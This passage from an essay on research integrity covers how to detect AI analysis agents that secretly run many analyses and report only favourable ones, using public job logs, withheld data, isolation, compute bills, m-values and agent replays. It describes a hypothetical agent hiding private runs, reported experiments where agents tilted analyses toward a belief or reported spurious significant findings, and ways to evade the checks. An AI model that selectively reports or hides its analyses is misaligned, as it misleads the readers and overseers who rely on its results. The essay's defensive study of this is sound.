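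The design also assumes that the data owner does not collude with the researchers. An owner with the unencrypted file can run any analysis privately and submit only the promising tests to the system. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues warn that someone who has seen enough published results may be able to reconstruct the data or guess the outcome of a test that nobody has run. They propose revealing only whether a result is significant, which limits the information leaked to one bit per test but hides the effect size.

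### OpenSAFELY's public log

OpenSAFELY, a platform in daily use for research on patients' health records in England, controls access to the data. According to OpenSAFELY, researchers write their code on dummy data, and the platform then runs it on the real records, which researchers never see. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, requires all code to be on GitHub before it runs. Researchers must also share their lists of clinical codes, according to the institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024). These lists matter for a multiverse because deciding which codes count as, say, asthma is an analytic choice.

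OpenSAFELY's *Event log* is a public list of all job requests. It gives each request's status, project, workspace, user's name, number of jobs completed out of the total, database, and start time to the second, with a link to the request. Failed requests stay on the list. On a page from September 2025, 11 of the 25 requests had failed. One workspace, for a project on illness after COVID-19, appears three times within four days. A request for 904 jobs failed after completing one, a request for 7 succeeded, and another for 896 was still running. This looks like ordinary debugging, and anyone can see that it happened. By June 2026, OpenSAFELY's *Logs* also showed request numbers, such as 26301 and 26302, which should make a deleted request easier to notice.

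The list doesn't include results. Researchers view their tables and graphs inside the secure environment, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). If agent B had used OpenSAFELY, a reader could see that it had submitted an earlier request and could read the code for all 144 branches, which would be enough to refute the claim that nothing else ran. The reader could not see how many branches were significant.

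One job can run hundreds of branches, as can one command in K-Dense BYOK's log, so readers have to check the public code as well as count the jobs. OpenSAFELY's log also covers only jobs run on OpenSAFELY, so it would miss an analysis of the same patients in another database. Unlike with STAR, readers also have to trust the operator to keep the log complete.

### Public data

Road accident records are often public, which lets researchers download them without requesting access. Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, point out that nobody can audit or enforce preregistration for public data, because a researcher may have downloaded the file before registering the plan. Any solution has to involve data that the researcher hasn't seen.

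The owner can publish only part of the dataset. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues use the example of MIMIC-III, a heavily studied dataset on about 40,000 critical-care patients. Its owner could have released 30,000 records for exploration and restricted access to the other 10,000 so they could be used for validation. Agent B could then run as many private multiverses as it liked on the public records, but a pattern that arose by chance would probably not appear in the withheld ones.

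Splitting the data protects against lucky results but not against biased methods. If leaving out traffic makes the lighting look more effective than it is, it will do so in both parts of the data, so an agent that picks its options for their bias will still benefit.

Some data, such as a single time series or the members of one social network, are hard to split. For these cases, Echenique and He propose that the owner publish a noisy version of the whole dataset and test claims on the original. Suppose the data show whether each of 100 people has a disease and which of a vast number of genetic variants they carry. Before publication, the owner flips each variant entry with a probability of 5%. A researcher without a hypothesis searches for a variant that matches the disease in all 100 published rows and, with enough variants, will find one. A coincidental match has a chance of only 0.95^100,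 or about 0.6%, of also holding in the original data, so it is almost always a *bait* created by the noise.

Noise in the data hardly affects an informed researcher. In the model, this researcher has two candidate variants, one that matches the disease in every patient and one that matches it in none. In the noisy data, the first matches in about 95 of the 100 rows and the second in about 5, so the researcher can still easily tell them apart.

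The noise would probably do little against agent B. The bait works because the researcher searches through an enormous number of variables, whereas agent B has one question and 144 ways of analysing it. Slightly noisy accident data would give similar results to the original data, so most of the branches that looked good would still look good. Echenique and He limit their argument to researchers with no preconceived story, which excludes an agent whose user wants to show that street lighting works.

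If the complete original data are already public, neither method helps and the agent needs new data. It could declare its branches now and run them on a city that installs its lights next year. This is slow, but it leaves the agent little to gain from running analyses privately.

### Keeping the outcomes from the agent

The person who runs the agent can also control it directly. The agent starts in an isolated environment with the traffic data, the weather data and a list of the districts, but with random numbers in place of the accident counts. It writes the code and declares its branches. A separate process then locks the declaration, inserts the real counts and runs the branches. A pipeline can divide the work further between one agent that makes the plan and another that runs it.

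However, the agent can't adapt its plan to problems in the real outcomes. For instance, it wouldn't know that the Poisson models for three months fail to converge, so the declaration needs a rule for such failures. This disadvantage seems acceptable, since most of these problems can be anticipated.

Isolation can fail in two ways. A language model may already know the results of a well-known study from its training data. The user, who has the real file, can also run a second copy of the agent outside the isolated environment and tell the first copy what to declare. Isolation therefore doesn't help a reader who suspects the user unless someone else sets it up and holds the data.

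### Comparing the bill with the log

A private run uses computing time, which may appear on a bill. If a cloud company charges for more processor-hours than the logged runs would have used, the agent may have run something it didn't record. The table uses invented bills to compare the lighting study, whose 144 branches take six minutes in total, with a multiverse in which each branch trains a neural network for a day on one processor.

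| Processor-hours | Lighting study | 144 neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Billed | 4 | 3,600 |
| Logged for the 144 branches | 0.1 | 3,456 |
| Not explained by the log | 3.9 | 144 |
| Needed for a private run of all 144 branches | 0.1 | 3,456 |

Some unexplained time is normal, because the machine keeps running while the agent reads files and writes code. In the lighting study, this time comes to 3.9 hours, which is enough for 39 private runs of the whole multiverse. A single private run would add only six minutes to the billed time. Real agents can spend an even larger share of their time on work other than running analyses. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, report experiments in which an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run.

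With the neural networks, a private run of all the branches would nearly double the total, from 3,600 to 7,056 hours. The 144 unexplained hours are enough for only six full branches.

Even so, the agent could get a rough preview by training every network on 1% of the data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, this takes about 35 hours in total, which fits easily into the unexplained time. The agent would learn less from these runs, but perhaps enough to drop the least promising options. The recorder should also log data preparation and test runs, so that less time remains unexplained and previews are harder to hide.

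Compute accounting is useful mainly for large training runs. The bill has to come from the provider, and it covers only one account, so it misses analyses run elsewhere. Anyone can run the lighting study on a laptop, but far fewer people have a second account with 3,456 spare processor-hours.

### The m-value

Without control over the data or the agent, a reader can still ask how unusual the report is. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, introduced the *m-value* (short for multiverse value) for this purpose. A p-value takes the analysis as given and allows for chance in the data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

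m = 2 × min( Pr[T ≤ t], Pr[T ≥ t] )

Here *t* is the reported result, and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set of defensible analyses of the same data. If 15 of 1,000 analyses in the set give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction. If the reported analysis was drawn at random from the reference set, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5% of such reports will have an m-value below 0.05.

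Researchers could rarely calculate this before, because nobody records all the analyses that people might have run. Miao and colleagues build the reference set with AI agents, a method they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*. They applied it to the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state:

1. A language model writes three short descriptions of a researcher, one in favour of immigration, one against it and one neutral.
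2. Twenty agents work under each description. Each agent fits ten analyses per round for ten rounds and can see its earlier results. This gives about 6,000 analyses in total.
3. The system logs every analysis, not only the one the agent prefers, and AI reviewers remove those with major errors. That left 4,392.
4. The m-value comes from the position of the reported result among these 4,392 results.

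The reference set cost about $100. The middle 95% of its results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 teams of human researchers who had studied the same question. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with a different company's agent, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

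They describe the excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also have other causes. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried, and an unfamiliar method can give an unusual result without any selection. Each team also contributed about 21 analyses on average. A team's analyses are unlikely to be independent of each other, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

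### Why ordinary review misses selection

The same experiments tested whether reviewers notice when agents select their results. For each of four questions, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the opposite. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to look for a particular answer. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, moved apart as the agents saw more results, and moved further apart when each agent chose its final analysis.

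An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%). This is probably the 86% that Balaji and colleagues credited to Bertran and colleagues. Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, and most of the reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). The AI and the experts saw a summary of the final analysis but not the search that led to it.

The pass rates are weak evidence that the analyses were sound. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of 40 analyses, or 70%, which is about the rate expected if two reviewers passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random. Miao and colleagues call the agreement moderate, using a measure designed for such lopsided rates. But the pass rates do show that an agent can choose its final analysis to suit a belief without most reviewers objecting.

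### Suspicion and proof

The m-value was designed for single results, but *T* can be any number that an analysis produces. For a multiverse report, *T* could be the share of significant branches, and the reference set could be the multiverses that other agents declare for the same question. Suppose 200 agents each declare a set of branches without seeing the outcomes, and only 3 of the sets give a share of 56% or more. The m-value is then 2 × 3/200 = 0.03 for both agent B, which picked its branches after a private run, and agent A, which didn't.

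Whether a low m-value should worry a reader depends on how common secret selection is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports come from agents that selected their branches secretly, and half of these have an m-value below 0.05. About 45 of the 900 honest reports also fall below 0.05. A reader who flags every report below that threshold would flag 95, and 50 of them (53%) would be dishonest. That justifies asking for more evidence, such as access to the machine or a test on new data, but rejecting a report on this basis alone would be unfair. An honest analysis may be unusual because it is better than the others. Its author may, for instance, have noticed an error in the weather file that everyone else missed.

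A normal m-value doesn't rule out unreported analyses. An agent that knows about the check can run several multiverses privately and report one that is favourable but not extreme enough to attract attention.

The result also depends on the reference set. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding a description of an extremely anti-immigration researcher could make a previously unusual anti-immigration result look normal, even with the same data and reported analysis. They also find that the newest models seem harder to steer with such descriptions, which would make a varied set harder to generate. Balaji and colleagues criticize the set as too narrow because the agents were instructed to vary seven kinds of choice, and a fixed list can miss others. Someone other than the person who files the report should therefore build the reference set.

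### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues take the opposite approach and vary the data while keeping the agent and its instructions fixed. They ask whether the agent chooses an analysis more often when that analysis gives a good result. They first run the reported analysis on many random subsamples of the data and sort these into two groups, depending on whether the p-value is at most as large as the reported one or larger. They then restart the agent on subsamples from each group and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is

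p × a / ( p × a + (1 − p) × b )

where *p* is the reported p-value, *a* is how often the agent repeats its choice on the favourable subsamples, and *b* is how often it does so on the others. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02 and repeats its choice in 60% of the favourable cases but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the two rates are equal, the p-value stays at 0.02.

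Agents with open-ended instructions need such a correction. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. In the simulations, the correction brought the rate close to the intended 5%. The agents' own accounts were less helpful. On the immigration data, one agent explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

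The method requires many replays (240 for each analysis in one set of experiments), and the subsamples have to look like real datasets. In early trials, agents noticed that the description of the data didn't match the smaller files and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The method also relies on the agent to describe its own analysis truthfully.

The method also assumes that nobody adjusted the instructions after seeing results. If agent B's user ran the 144 branches privately and then wrote the 36 chosen ones into the instructions, every replay would declare the same 36 branches regardless of the data. The two rates would be equal, and the method would leave the p-values unchanged. Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of human selection, because they can replay an agent but not its user.
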